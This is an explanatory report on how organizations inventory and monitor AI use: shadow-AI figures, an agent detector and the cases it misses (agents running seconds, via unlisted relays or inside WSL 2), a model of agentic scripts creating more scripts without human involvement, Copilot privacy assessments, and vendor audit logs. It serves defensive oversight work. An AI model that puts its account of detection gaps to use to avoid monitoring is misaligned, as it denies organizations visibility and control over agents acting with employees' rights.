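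*Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Reco, one such company, analysed anonymized data from 62 large enterprises. According to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* (2026), the organizations had authorized 79% of their cloud applications, while 80% of their AI tools had no oversight. These percentages count tools, not users or data, so an extension that one person tried once counts as much as a chatbot that a thousand people use daily. The AI total also includes browser extensions and MCP servers, small programs that give an AI agent access to other systems through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Many organizations have never had an approval procedure for either.

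Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* (2026) reports Reco's estimate of 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees at smaller firms, but describes the data as coming from large enterprises. Anyone who wants to use the estimate should first ask Reco which small firms it covers.

Snyk, which sells security software to developers, found that 50.8% of developers in a sample of nearly 10,000 development environments had at least one MCP server on their machines. It also reports that security teams know about roughly a third of their organization's real AI footprint. Canale and Soulis cite both figures and describe the second as a vendor's study of its own discovery customers. Snyk could count only what its product found, so the share that security teams know about could be lower. It could also be higher at organizations with few developers.

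### The Canale and Soulis detector

Most of the methods above look for products, but Canale and Soulis wanted to find AI agents that are not products. An employee can write an agent in a few dozen lines of Python that sends text to a model, receives instructions and carries them out on the laptop. Such a script has no installer and no name that a catalog could list. While it runs, there is little to detect beyond a shell, the program through which it executes commands, and a connection to a model.

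The program Agent Detector scans Windows laptops every hour. It reads information that Windows already keeps, such as running programs, open connections, installed software and configuration files. It does not read prompts or documents, and it does not block anything. When it finds an unapproved tool, the employee has to acknowledge a notice that refers to the organization's AI policy.

The scan uses a catalog with 39 tools and 184 entries for the network addresses software uses to reach AI services. Fifty of these entries belong to model providers such as OpenAI and Mistral. Another 25 belong to aggregators, which resell many providers' models through one address, and seven to relays, which pass requests to a provider under a different domain name. In an inventory, an aggregator or relay counts as a separate recipient, and the record of a connection to it does not show which model maker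 received the text.

#### The behavioural twin

Security software often recognises unknown programs by what they do, but this may not distinguish agents from ordinary software. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands in between. This looks suspicious, but many ordinary programs do it too, including installers and administrators' scripts.

Canale and Soulis formalize this difficulty by describing a running program by its behaviour β, such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections, and its identity ι, which covers names and addresses, including those of the remote service. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). A detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give both the same result, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm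 about its twin.

For example, a script might contact a model every five seconds and run a command each time. Its twin is the same script with the model's address replaced by that of a public software library. The proof is trivial, as Canale and Soulis say. How much it matters in practice depends on how common near-twins are, and they are common on developers' machines. The argument does not rule out a detector that uses finer details of behaviour, such as the timing with which parts of a model's answer arrive, but Canale and Soulis did not test one.

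#### The test

Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not agents on their own (such as a program that calls a model but has no tools) and 9 harmless programs. The harmless programs were three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks, and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting but did not use AI. The agents contacted real services or local stand-ins, using invalid keys so that no prompt carried data off the machine. Each program ran for about half a minute, and the researchers repeated the whole set five times as an ordinary user and five times as an administrator.

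This table shows how Agent Detector compared with three simpler rules for the ordinary user. A program counts as flagged if the rule flagged it in most of the five runs.

| Rule | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Program has the name of a known AI tool | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
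| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The four false alarms were the three twins and a routine software package installation. Agent Detector avoided them because it checks the identity of the remote service before it considers behaviour. It also found all three AI components. The name-based rule found none of the synthetic agents because they had no product names, though it did find the real AI tools on the same laptop.

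The perfect score overstates how well the detector works, as its makers acknowledge. The detector found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and it found 11 of 12 when run with administrator rights. Canale and Soulis had also corrected two of its rules after earlier versions failed on these same programs, so part of the test only confirms that the corrections work. Because the test covered so few programs on one laptop, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found runs from 74% to 100%.

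#### Agents between scans

The scans in the main test ran seconds after each agent started, when agents are easiest to find, so Canale and Soulis ran two more experiments on timing.

For the first, they wrote an agent that called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. They scanned 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes, and the detector reported the agent in 15 scans, or 38%. The agent was working throughout those scans, so an hourly scan would detect an agent that someone uses for a few minutes a day far less often.

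The second experiment concerned the many AI services that sit behind content-delivery networks. These networks' addresses also serve unrelated websites, so an address alone does not identify the service. The detector instead checks the laptop's short-lived record of domain names it recently turned into addresses. This record expired after two to five minutes for Mistral, Groq and the aggregator OpenRouter, and within a minute for OpenAI. The agents stayed connected for the full six minutes, but after 295 seconds the detector could not match any of the connections to a service.

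Anthropic publishes a range of addresses that only its service uses, so the detector can recognise a connection to Claude at any time. A report on an organization's laptops could therefore show more use of Claude than of OpenAI's models because Claude is easier to identify. Anyone who copies such a report into the inventory should record this possible bias.

The scan missed some agents entirely. One ran for only five seconds and finished before the scan. Another used a relay that was not in the catalog, and a third ran inside WSL 2, a Linux system within Windows. Continuous monitoring would catch short-lived agents like the first, but it produces far more data and still has to identify the service an agent connects to.

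The catalog also goes out of date. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent used to keep its settings in a particular folder, and Agent Detector treated that folder as evidence of the agent. The Copilot software embedded in a popular code editor now uses the same folder, so an earlier version of Agent Detector reported traces of a command-line agent that nobody had installed. Even a correct finding may not mean that anybody used the tool, since two of the AI applications on the test laptop run background services all the time.

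A finding from the detector identifies the tool, the user, the time and often the recipient. Canale and Soulis chose not to read content, partly because the scanner monitors employees, so a finding doesn't show which data the tool received. Even without content, hourly findings add up to a timeline of when a person works with an agent. Under the GDPR, a company can usually rely on its legitimate interest in security as the legal basis for this monitoring, but public authorities performing their official tasks need a different one. In France, employers with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before they introduce such monitoring.

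### The growth model

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make shadow IT grow in a new way. Employees used to acquire unapproved tools that others had built. With agents they can build their own almost for free, and some of those tools are agents that can build more. Canale and Soulis call the resulting scripts, automations and MCP servers "artifacts".

For ordinary shadow IT, they write the number of unapproved tools in the next month as

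S(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) S(*t*) + κ A(*t*)

Here A is the number of employees who use unapproved tools, κ is the number of tools each of them acquires per month, and δ is the share of existing tools that the organization retires or people abandon each month. Once all N employees use unapproved tools, the number of tools levels off at κN/δ.

For agents, the number of artifacts X follows

X(*t*+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(*t*) + ρ A(*t*)

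Each user of an agent now creates ρ artifacts per month. A share φ of all artifacts is agentic, and each of these creates σ new ones per month without a person's involvement. If σφ < δ, the number of artifacts levels off at ρN/(δ − σφ). If σφ > δ, agentic artifacts create new ones faster than artifacts disappear, and the number grows exponentially, however many employees there are.

If one artifact in five is agentic and each of those creates a new one every two months, σφ is 0.1. If 5% of artifacts disappear each month, the stock then grows by at least 5% a month and doubles within about 14 months. If the organization finds and retires enough artifacts to raise δ to 15%, and each user creates one every two months, the number levels off at ten per employee. That is still ten times the level of ordinary shadow IT in Canale and Soulis's illustration.

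They offer this as an argument, know of no measurement of σ, and do not claim that any organization is above the threshold. The equation is linear, so it gives exponential growth whenever σφ exceeds δ, but people in a real office run out of time, money and useful tasks. Many home-made scripts may also fall out of use within weeks, which would keep δ high without any effort by the IT department. The model is most useful for showing what an organization would have to measure, such as how many artifacts it finds, how many of those call an AI model, and how many an agent created without being asked.

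### Banning tools or offering approved ones

Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. The case for a ban is strongest where staff handle such data. The maker of an unapproved tool usually has no data processing agreement with the organization, and nobody can reliably get the data back. A ban also gives employees a clear rule, which many of them lack, and the IT department can partly enforce it by blocking websites and listed programs.

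Canale and Soulis, however, argue that blocking pushes staff towards personal devices and other channels that the organization cannot observe. They also cite a 2026 model by Bello and Hastings, in which prohibition left about as much risk as baseline measures did. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how staff respond. The argument about personal devices is plausible, but Canale and Soulis give no measurements of behaviour before and after a ban. Still, 61% of employees have concealed their use of AI at least once, which suggests that many would hide it from an employer that banned it.

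The success of a ban is also hard to judge, because a chatbot disappears from the proxy log both when staff stop using it and when they switch to using it on their phones. An anonymous survey would be one of the few ways to tell which has happened.

An approved tool comes with a contract, settings and usually an audit log, so the organization can describe the tool's data flows much better than a free chatbot's. The European Parliament's own AI platform is a move toward approved tools. But an approved assistant that can search mail and shared folders may receive far more data than a chatbot that employees paste text into.

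Whether staff switch to approved tools depends on why they used unapproved ones. If they had nothing suitable, a good alternative should help. If they prefer a particular model, or don't want their employer to know how much of their work AI does, a tool that logs every prompt will not attract them. Hale describes companies bringing in more AI than ever while employees increasingly work around it, which suggests supplying tools is not enough. An organization could test this by introducing its approved tool in some departments first and comparing their proxy logs and survey answers with those of the other departments.

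Telling employees about the policy is a milder measure than either. Agent Detector's notice does this at the moment of use, and it seems well suited to the many people who do not know whether they may use a tool. Canale and Soulis have not yet tested whether the notice changes what people do. In the survey of security chiefs for Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), nearly 24% of French organizations do no more than notify users when they find shadow AI. Okta, which sells access controls, considers these organizations exposed as a result.

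On this evidence, blocking makes most sense for tools that would receive data the organization is not allowed to share, and for agents that act with an employee's full rights. For the rest, an approved alternative and a clear notice are more likely than blocking to keep use visible to the organization. A blocked tool should stay in the inventory, with the date of the block and any data staff remember giving it, because the recipient may still hold that data.

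## Measuring network traffic and telemetry

The proxy logs that reveal unapproved tools also cover approved software, but encryption hides what each program sent. An organization can still read the traffic of its own machines because it controls which certificates they accept.

When a laptop opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that the server may use a particular name. The laptop accepts the certificate if the signature comes from an authority on a list stored on the machine. The IT department can add its own authority to that list and place a proxy between the laptop and the internet. When the mail program tries to reach Microsoft, the proxy answers with a certificate in Microsoft's name, signed by the organization's authority. The mail program accepts it and encrypts its data for the proxy, which decrypts the data, stores a copy and forwards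 it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

Some organizations decrypt all their staff's traffic in this way to look for malware, but an inventory needs much less. A technician can set up one laptop with an account for an invented employee, use one AI feature at a time, and note which servers the software contacts and what it sends them. This avoids collecting real employees' passwords and private browsing.

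### Where interception fails

Some applications contain a copy of the vendor's certificate or public key and refuse any other, a practice called certificate pinning. Pinning protects users from criminals who intercept traffic with a proxy, but it also blocks the organization's own proxy. The connection fails, and the technician learns little more than the server's name. The same feature is often available in a browser, where interception usually works, though the browser version may send different data.

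Vendors also ask customers not to intercept network traffic. Microsoft strongly recommends that customers remove or bypass third-party devices that duplicate its cloud's security functions. itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot transition to the cloud.microsoft domain* reposts a notice asking administrators to exempt that domain from decryption, packet inspection and network-level DLP rules. Part of the reason is that Copilot keeps a two-way channel called a WebSocket open while it works. Microsoft warns that many proxies disrupt these channels or cannot handle them, so that nothing happens when a user clicks the Copilot icon.

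Microsoft has a commercial interest in customers relying on its security products instead of a competitor's. But Cisco, which sells inspection equipment, also tells customers to exempt Microsoft 365 from decryption, and lists slow email, SharePoint problems and poor Teams calls as typical symptoms when they don't. The advice is probably sound for an office of two thousand people, but it matters less on a test laptop, where a technician can put up with slow email for a day.

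Exemptions from decryption are easy to forget. Zscaler's *About Microsoft One Click Options* describes a setting in a widely sold inspection product that exempts names and address ranges listed by Microsoft. With this setting on, a security manager may truthfully say that the proxy decrypts web traffic, even though it forwards Copilot's connections without decrypting them. If an inventory cites the proxy as evidence, the entry should record whether the AI vendor's addresses are exempt.

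Without decryption, the technician can see only the addresses, which identify embedded AI poorly. According to Microsoft, Copilot often uses the same connections and addresses as the other Microsoft 365 applications. The address list in Microsoft's *Manage Copilot* includes general Office domains, the interface to mail and files, and what appear, from their names, to be collection points for event data.

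The addresses also change. In August, Microsoft (2026) announced that Copilot Chat in the Edge browser would move from an address under Outlook's domain to a different one, and gave administrators until 24 September to update their lists. Counts of visits to the old address would have made Copilot Chat appear to fall out of use that autumn. Another feature, Copilot Cowork, uses addresses that belong to Power Apps, Microsoft's platform for building business applications, and Microsoft (2026) warns that the part of the address assigned to each customer may change.

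### The clerk's request under interception

Even if a technician repeats the clerk's "summarise" request on the test laptop and decryption works, the office's proxy can't capture much of Copilot's work, because it takes place between Microsoft's servers.

| Step | What the proxy can record | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk clicks "summarise" | Time, account, server and the instruction that the mail program sends | Any text that Microsoft takes from the mailbox in its own cloud |
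| Copilot adds other material | Sources listed with the answer, if any | Which files Copilot fetched and which passages went to the model |
| A model writes the summary | The answer as it arrives | Whose model wrote it, and in which country |
| Copilot searches the web | Any web sources in the answer | The query to Bing and whatever accompanied it |
| The software reports on its use | Telemetry that leaves the laptop | Records that the servers create, and how long Microsoft keeps them |

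Searching captured network traffic for the text of an email may not show whether an AI model received it. In Microsoft's example of a user who asks for a summary of a Word document, the data sent to Microsoft can include the document's contents. But an office that uses Microsoft's cloud for email already stores its messages there, so the mail program may need to send only a reference to the thread. The model may then receive the full text even though none of it appears in the captured traffic.

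A planted phrase can partly make up for this. The technician puts an invented project name into a file that the test account can open but has not opened, and asks Copilot a question that only this file answers. If the name appears in the answer, Copilot must have sent at least part of the file to a model. If it doesn't appear, the technician learns little, because the model may have received the file and left the name out.

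Interception would also miss flex routing and requests that Microsoft passes to Anthropic, because in both cases the laptop would contact Microsoft as usual. For the 11 applications in the hypothetical municipality whose vendors do not disclose where they process data, interception could therefore show which server receives the data first, but not where it is processed.

### The Dutch tests of Copilot

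The most thorough public tests of Copilot come from the Netherlands. SLM Rijk, the office that manages the central government's contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, assessed Copilot and set out its findings in a memo of 18 December 2024, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024). SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, published its own assessment at the same time, with help from the consultancy Privacy Company. SURF's assessment runs to 213 pages, according to Computable, and covers the paid education version. VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) adds that the assessment looked at use by employees and adult students, because Microsoft does not sell the paid licence for minors.

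Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It relied on documents for the Danish assessment, whereas Privacy Company tested Copilot itself. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025) reports that, for a 217-page update in September 2025, the company intercepted network traffic while testers used Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser, and captured cookies and telemetry. The assessors also examined Microsoft's replies to access requests, which the GDPR lets people use to ask an organization for the personal data it holds about them. Testers who know exactly what they did in Copilot and have a copy of what their laptops sent can check whether a reply is complete.

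#### Four high risks

Both assessments identified four high risks. *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note from the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, the information security service for Dutch municipalities, discusses each.

The access requests exposed a risk that employees could not find out what Microsoft had recorded about them. Microsoft's replies on the use of Copilot were incomplete and hard to understand, and organizations needed an expensive licence to retrieve the data easily.

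Microsoft also did not document which personal data it collected about the use of Copilot. The assessors could not establish whether it kept prompts or fragments of them. Microsoft grouped all the diagnostic data about its online services, including telemetry from the browser version, under one name, Required Service Data.

Under the contract, Microsoft could keep personal data for as long as the user remained a customer, plus 180 days, which could exceed ten years for a long-serving municipal employee. This retention period raised the risk that someone could identify people from pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces the name.

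The remaining high risk concerned answers that contain wrong or incomplete personal data. Microsoft claimed that the answers were becoming more reliable but gave customers no measurements. It also did not adequately explain its "Responsible AI" filter, which blocks or alters some content. This risk is partly about accuracy and less about where data goes, but a test described by PPC Land bears on both. A tester asked Copilot about international data transfers, and it suggested five recent papers with different titles. All five cited the same one of the ten articles available in SharePoint. The sources under an answer can therefore be wrong, so they are a poor record of what Copilot read.

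SLM Rijk attributed the high risks mainly to Microsoft's insufficient transparency about how it handles personal data. It had repeatedly contacted Microsoft and suggested remedies, but had received no concrete commitments. It concluded that public bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law. Existing pilots could continue if they stayed manageable, for instance with enough internal supervision and no use aimed at personal data. The office had also started assessing Copilot's effects on other fundamental rights, but stopped because the method did not suit a general-purpose AI system.

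The DPIA advised organizations not to use Copilot until Microsoft had made specified changes. In its advice to municipalities, the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst limited this to uses that involve personal data, since having Copilot draft a notice about a public event carries little risk. It also advised them never to use Copilot with medical or criminal records.

The service also listed three routes by which Microsoft could receive content for its own commercial purposes: web search through Bing, the consumer versions of Copilot in Office and Windows, and Microsoft's public feedback forum. Staff could use the consumer versions even when their organization had tried to block Copilot, though administrators could close all three routes centrally. An organization that lists only the Copilot it pays for would miss the consumer version, which handles the same documents under different terms.

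#### Required Service Data

An administrator can choose how much diagnostic data the Office applications send, but according to the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, Copilot collects Required Service Data whatever diagnostic data setting the user has chosen. Microsoft states that customers can use its privacy controls to prevent Copilot from generating this data. Both statements can be true because the relevant controls turn Copilot off. No setting stops Copilot's Required Service Data while keeping Copilot running. Some services, such as licence checks and software updates, always send such data, and nobody can turn them off.

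The name is confusing because Microsoft uses it for more than telemetry. In Microsoft's definition, it means all the data needed when someone uses an online service through the Office applications, and it has three parts:

- Service calls are the instructions needed to carry out the request, including the laptop's network address so that the answer can return.
- Content is the prompt and any grounding material, such as the document that the user wants summarised.
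- Service-related diagnostic data describes how the request went, for instance how long Copilot took and whether the user kept the summary.

As Microsoft defines it, Required Service Data includes the organization's documents, although Microsoft says the diagnostic part does not. Privacy Company uses the term more narrowly, for pseudonymous metadata. An inventory entry that reads "Required Service Data: no content" is therefore ambiguous, and it is false under Microsoft's definition. Listing the three parts separately would be safer.

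#### Microsoft's commitments

Aleš Holeček, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, replied to the Dutch government for the company in a letter that Belghmidi published in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. He conceded that the concept of Required Service Data had "continued to cause confusion" for the Dutch side, and set a deadline of 4 April 2025 for four commitments.

Microsoft's firmest commitment was on retention. It would keep personal data in service-related diagnostic data for no more than 18 months, except where it needed the data for security or legal reasons. It would also provide a guide to reading its replies to access requests, and more detailed categories of service data with their purposes and typical retention periods. On accuracy, it promised only to discuss an approach, investigate options and provide "insights". It also wrote that it understood the Dutch government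 would amend its DPIA to reflect that the concerns had been addressed. This was optimistic, because Microsoft had yet to carry out the promises in the letter.

Microsoft reported that it had met the commitments ahead of the deadline and that the changes would benefit all its commercial customers (de Ranitz, *Microsoft Update*). SURF acknowledged progress in June 2025 but remained cautious.

#### The September 2025 update

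The assessors rated the risks again in September 2025. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium risks, nine low risks and no high risks, where there had previously been four.

| Risk | December 2024 | September 2025 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete replies to access requests | High | Low | Microsoft gave better access to the data and explained empty fields |
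| Undocumented data about use | High | Low | Microsoft published more documentation |
| Long retention of pseudonymous data | High | Medium | Microsoft introduced a limit of 18 months |
| Inaccurate personal data in answers | High | Medium | Microsoft announced changes to the interface |

SURF stopped advising institutions against using Copilot and recommended restraint instead. Privacy Company described Microsoft's measures on the two medium risks as insufficient or not yet verifiable, and warned that SURF might rate those risks as high again if Microsoft did too little. The low ratings also depend on the institution taking the recommended measures, including blocking access to Bing, so the September result doesn't apply to a university that hasn't changed its settings.

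The assessors thought retaining the data for 18 months was excessive. Microsoft replied that it might need the data for that long for the purposes agreed in the contract. According to PPC Land, customers can in theory shorten the period by deleting a user's account or leaving Microsoft 365, but neither is practical for a current employee.

The interception recorded 208 types of telemetry event during the use of Copilot. This count does not show how many messages a user's laptop sends in a day or how sensitive any of them is, and it covers only the functions and versions that the testers used. But other organizations can compare it with their own measurements, and nobody outside Microsoft could have produced it without interception.

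Microsoft also said that some fields in its replies to access requests were empty because it collects no data for them. Testers can check this for events that leave a laptop, since the same fields should be empty in the intercepted copy, but not for records created on Microsoft's servers. According to PPC Land, some of Microsoft's other measures are confidential, so a municipality that reads the report has to take the assessors' word for part of the improvement.

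#### The position in May 2026

SLM Rijk and SURF assessed Copilot again, and Microsoft published its account of the result on 27 May 2026. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports that the advice did not change and the same two medium risks remained. Kimmijser, who leads Microsoft's public sector business in the Netherlands, also writes that Copilot is the only AI product in the country to have undergone a full DPIA. Even if that is an exaggeration, most organizations will not find a comparable test for the AI features of their other software.

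The reassessment also predates the new default for Claude, due on 9 December. A technician who repeats the interception after that date may see no change, because the laptop will still send its requests to Microsoft.

#### Which of Microsoft's claims outsiders could check

In his update, Kimmijser repeats Microsoft's position that diagnostic data "does not include customer data". Outsiders can examine diagnostic events in three ways: with Microsoft's Diagnostic Data Viewer, with a network analyser, or through the export that Microsoft produces for an access request. Only the analyser does not rely on Microsoft's software or staff to select what is shown.

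According to Microsoft's documentation, the common fields in telemetry events include the device's name and identifier, the customer's account number, the country from which the device connected, and a code for the user. Microsoft's example, from Outlook on an Android phone, records to the millisecond when someone marked a message as read, but does not include the message itself. It also has empty fields for a search term and a search result, and a tester could check whether they stay empty after a search.

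None of this is content in the ordinary sense, but Microsoft acknowledges that the codes count as personal data because they can ultimately be linked to a person. One group of events also includes information derived from content, such as the number of tables in a document. Microsoft applies its commitments for customer data to that information, so whether diagnostic data "includes" customer data depends partly on whether such facts about a document count as customer data. Device names could also identify people, since some organizations name laptops after their users.

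An earlier test by the same consultancy supports Microsoft's position with a reservation. Privacy Company's *New DPIA for the Dutch government and universities*, which covered Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint, reports that the telemetry sent to the United States was limited in scope and contained only pseudonymous personal data, with one exception. The testers could establish this because the data left a device they controlled. Interception cannot confirm Microsoft's claims about what its servers record during a Copilot request, about deletion after 18 months, or about the purposes for which its staff use the data. An access request returns only what Microsoft finds and chooses to export.

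Diagnostic logs are different from diagnostic data. When a user reports a problem with Copilot, an administrator can send logs to Microsoft on that person's behalf. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Open Nature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Diagnostic Logs*, these logs contain prompts and responses in plain text, which the administrator can read. The inventory should list the logs separately, because a support case can send Microsoft the content that the company says its diagnostic data excludes.

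### What idle computers send

Software also sends data when nobody is using it, and a technician has to know how much before attributing traffic to an AI feature. Conwill, Scheirer and Scheirer (*Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?*, 2026) measured this idle traffic on two identical Dell laptops, one with a default installation of Windows and one with Ubuntu, a version of Linux. They left each machine idle for an hour on a university's guest Wi-Fi and recorded its connections. They did not decrypt the traffic, and they counted only transfers of more than 1,000 bytes, to exclude the small messages that keep a connection open.

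| System | Organization contacted | Contacts | Bytes sent in larger transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Microsoft | 648 | 116,733 |
| Windows | Akamai, a content-delivery network | 213 | 2,416 |
| Windows | Google | 22 | 1,402 |
| Ubuntu | Canonical, which maintains Ubuntu | 63 | 0 |

Both laptops also contacted the university's own network, and Windows contacted Cloudflare twice, without larger transfers.

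The 116,733 bytes could hold about 20,000 words of plain text, or they could consist entirely of device status reports and update checks. The researchers acknowledge that they had no way to tell. The 1,000-byte threshold doesn't separate user data from maintenance traffic either, and a brief telemetry event can fall below it, so the zero for Ubuntu doesn't prove that it sent no information about its user. The comparison also covers one hour on one laptop for each system, with default settings that a managed office computer would probably not have.

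Conwill and colleagues then ran tests with a browser open but idle. They tried to remove the background traffic by excluding every address that the operating system had contacted in the first test. On Windows, the laptop still contacted other Microsoft addresses, sending them 40,066 bytes in the hour with Firefox, 105,322 with Chrome and 192,864 with Brave. The researchers suspected that this was background traffic from Windows, not the browsers.

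Background traffic varied nearly fivefold between tests and moved to new addresses, which makes it hard to measure Copilot's traffic by subtracting an idle hour from an hour with the assistant in use. The traffic from summarizing a short email might well be smaller than that variation. Repeating both recordings many times would help, but decrypting the traffic would help more because the technician could then sort the messages by content.

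### What encrypted traffic reveals

Packet sizes and timing remain visible even when traffic can't be decrypted. Language models produce their answers piece by piece, and most services send each piece when it is ready. A slower model leaves longer gaps between packets, and a longer answer produces more packets. Canale and Soulis did not test whether such details could reveal a home-made agent.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) measured what the time, size and direction of packets reveal about the use of AI. The researchers sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models, which gave 60,000 exchanges. The prompts fell into six categories, such as summarisation, programming and mathematical reasoning. Using only these packet details, without addresses or content, the researchers computed 168 statistics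 for each exchange and trained a classifier on labelled examples.

The classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, averaged over the ten models, compared with 10% for guessing. It identified the category of the prompt with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. In separate tests, teams of AI agents worked on tasks from ten categories, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning, and the classifier identified the category with up to 90.7% accuracy. It could still identify the category from the traffic of only one agent in the team. Rewording the prompts reduced the classifier's ability to identify models but did not eliminate it.

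A network operator between the office and the vendor may therefore learn something about staff's AI use without breaking the encryption, and a subprocessor list would not include that operator. The operator could usually identify the service from an unencrypted name or address anyway, so the additional leak is the kind of work someone is doing. A hospital or a law firm might care about that even if no text is exposed.

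An organization could in principle use the same technique by having a technician switch Claude on and off for a test account, record the packets in both states, and train a classifier to recognise which model answers. This would be one of the few ways an outsider could notice a change inside the vendor's systems, such as the one in Microsoft's plan for 9 December. Nobody in the Dutch tests is reported to have tried it.

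The classifier would probably work less well on Copilot than the benchmark suggests. Pouryousef and colleagues ran open models on their own server, where nothing regrouped the packets on the way. Copilot's answers pass through Microsoft's systems, which may combine or delay packets. The classifier could only choose among models it had seen in training, so it would assign an unfamiliar model to one of the known ones. The 60 prompts, in six categories, cover a small part of what employees ask. In the tests of agent teams, all the agents used the same small model.

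A working classifier would add a probable model, a probable type of task and a date to the inventory. It would not identify the email that the clerk summarised or the contract that Copilot added to it. To find those, an investigator would have to consult the vendor's records.

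## Checking the vendor's logs and access rules

Microsoft records the clerk's request in Microsoft Purview, the part of Microsoft 365 that administrators use for compliance and investigations. Its audit log normally records each use of Copilot and lists the emails and files that Copilot opened. The office cannot get that list by intercepting traffic on its own network. According to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a guide for administrators, auditing is on by default for business customers, so many offices already have these entries.

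### What a Copilot entry contains

The entry for the request to summarise the supplier's emails would show the clerk's account, the time, the application (Outlook) and each item that Copilot opened. According to Microsoft's reference page, the fields for each item include its name and location, the identifier of its sensitivity label, whether Copilot read, created or changed it, and whether a policy blocked the attempt. If Copilot searched the web, the entry contains the value "BingWebSearch". The entry also gives the name, version and maker of the model that answered.

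The logs' model field records which model handled a request, which interception would miss. After 9 December, an administrator at the Danish agency that never opened the Claude setting can export the Copilot entries and search that field for Anthropic. It is harder to find where a request was processed. The only location field in Microsoft's table of common properties is the user's region, so an entry would probably look the same whether the request stayed in Europe or flex routing sent it to Canada.

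The log also names items without recording which passages Copilot took from them. A 90-page contract looks the same in the log whether Copilot sent the model one sentence or the whole text. Someone may also have edited the contract since the request. An office can set up a retention label that preserves the version of each file Copilot referred to, but it has to do this before the request.

According to Microsoft's overview of Purview, the audit log captures prompts and responses, but the sample entry on the reference page contains only their identifiers. The text is stored in the user's mailbox, where investigators can retrieve it with Purview's search tool for legal cases. It has separate retention rules, so it can be deleted before or after the log entry. If an inventory lists prompts as logged, a reader should check whether its author meant the text or the identifiers.

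According to an undated Microsoft guide, the logs also omit the device the employee used and Copilot use in Teams when transcripts are off. The guide lists changes to Copilot's settings as missing too, but the reference page contradicts this, so the other two omissions may also be out of date.

The standard log covers only Microsoft's own AI products. Purview can log the use of other companies' AI tools, but the organization has to turn this on and pay by the number of records. The hypothetical municipality has 46 applications with AI features, and its staff would have to find out whether each vendor other than Microsoft keeps a log.

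### Who can read the log, and for how long

An administrator needs the "Audit Logs" or "View-Only Audit Logs" role to search the log, and a different role to read the text of prompts in Purview's activity reports. A data protection officer can therefore find out which files Copilot opened without reading what employees asked it.

Purview keeps Copilot log entries for 180 days by default. If a citizen asked on 5 December 2026 whether her medical letter had gone to a language model, an office with default settings could search back only to about 8 June. Microsoft's E5 licence raises the default to a year for records from email, file storage and sign-ins, but Microsoft does not list Copilot among the services that get the longer period. In December, an office with an E5 licence and default settings could find out who had opened the supplier's contract directly in March, but not whether Copilot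 had read it for someone that month.

An administrator can extend the retention period for Copilot entries to a year with E5, or to ten years with an additional licence. The licence must belong to the employee whose activity is logged. A new policy does not extend the retention of existing entries, so adopting one after an incident is too late for the entries an office most needs.

Longer retention carries a legal risk, though. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the law firm Redgrave's concern that if the records show Copilot opened a file, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file as potentially relevant, even if Copilot only skimmed it while looking for an answer. A legal department may therefore prefer a shorter retention period than the data protection officer.

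### How Google divides the record

Google Workspace, a competitor to Microsoft 365, spreads similar information over several logs. The log for Gemini, Google's AI assistant, records the user, application, action (such as summarising an email thread), time and device details. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists no attribute for the items that Gemini opened or the model that answered, although Google notes that the list is not exhaustive.

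The items Gemini reads appear in the logs of the services that store them. Google (2024) announced that the Google Drive log would record one event for each file Gemini used. The equivalent for email came more than a year later, with Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025), so a Gmail log from the spring of 2025 would not show which emails Gemini had read. To find out which items went into a summary, an investigator has to match the Gemini log with the Drive and Gmail logs by user and time, which may be difficult if the employee made several requests in quick succession.

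| Part of the record | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini in Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| User, time and application | Copilot entry | Gemini log |
| Emails and files opened | Copilot entry | Gmail and Drive logs |
| Device | Missing, according to the undated guide | Gemini log |
| Model | Copilot entry | No attribute listed |
| Text of prompt and answer | User's mailbox | Archive tool, for the separate Gemini app |
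| Default retention of the log | 180 days | Generally six months |

In June, Google (2026) extended the retention rules and legal holds in Vault, its archive tool, to conversations in the Gemini app. It excluded features embedded in other applications, such as "Help me write" in Gmail, because Google does not retain those interactions in the same way. An organization therefore can't rely on these rules to preserve what employees ask Gemini to do inside Gmail.

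### How labels and DLP rules are supposed to work

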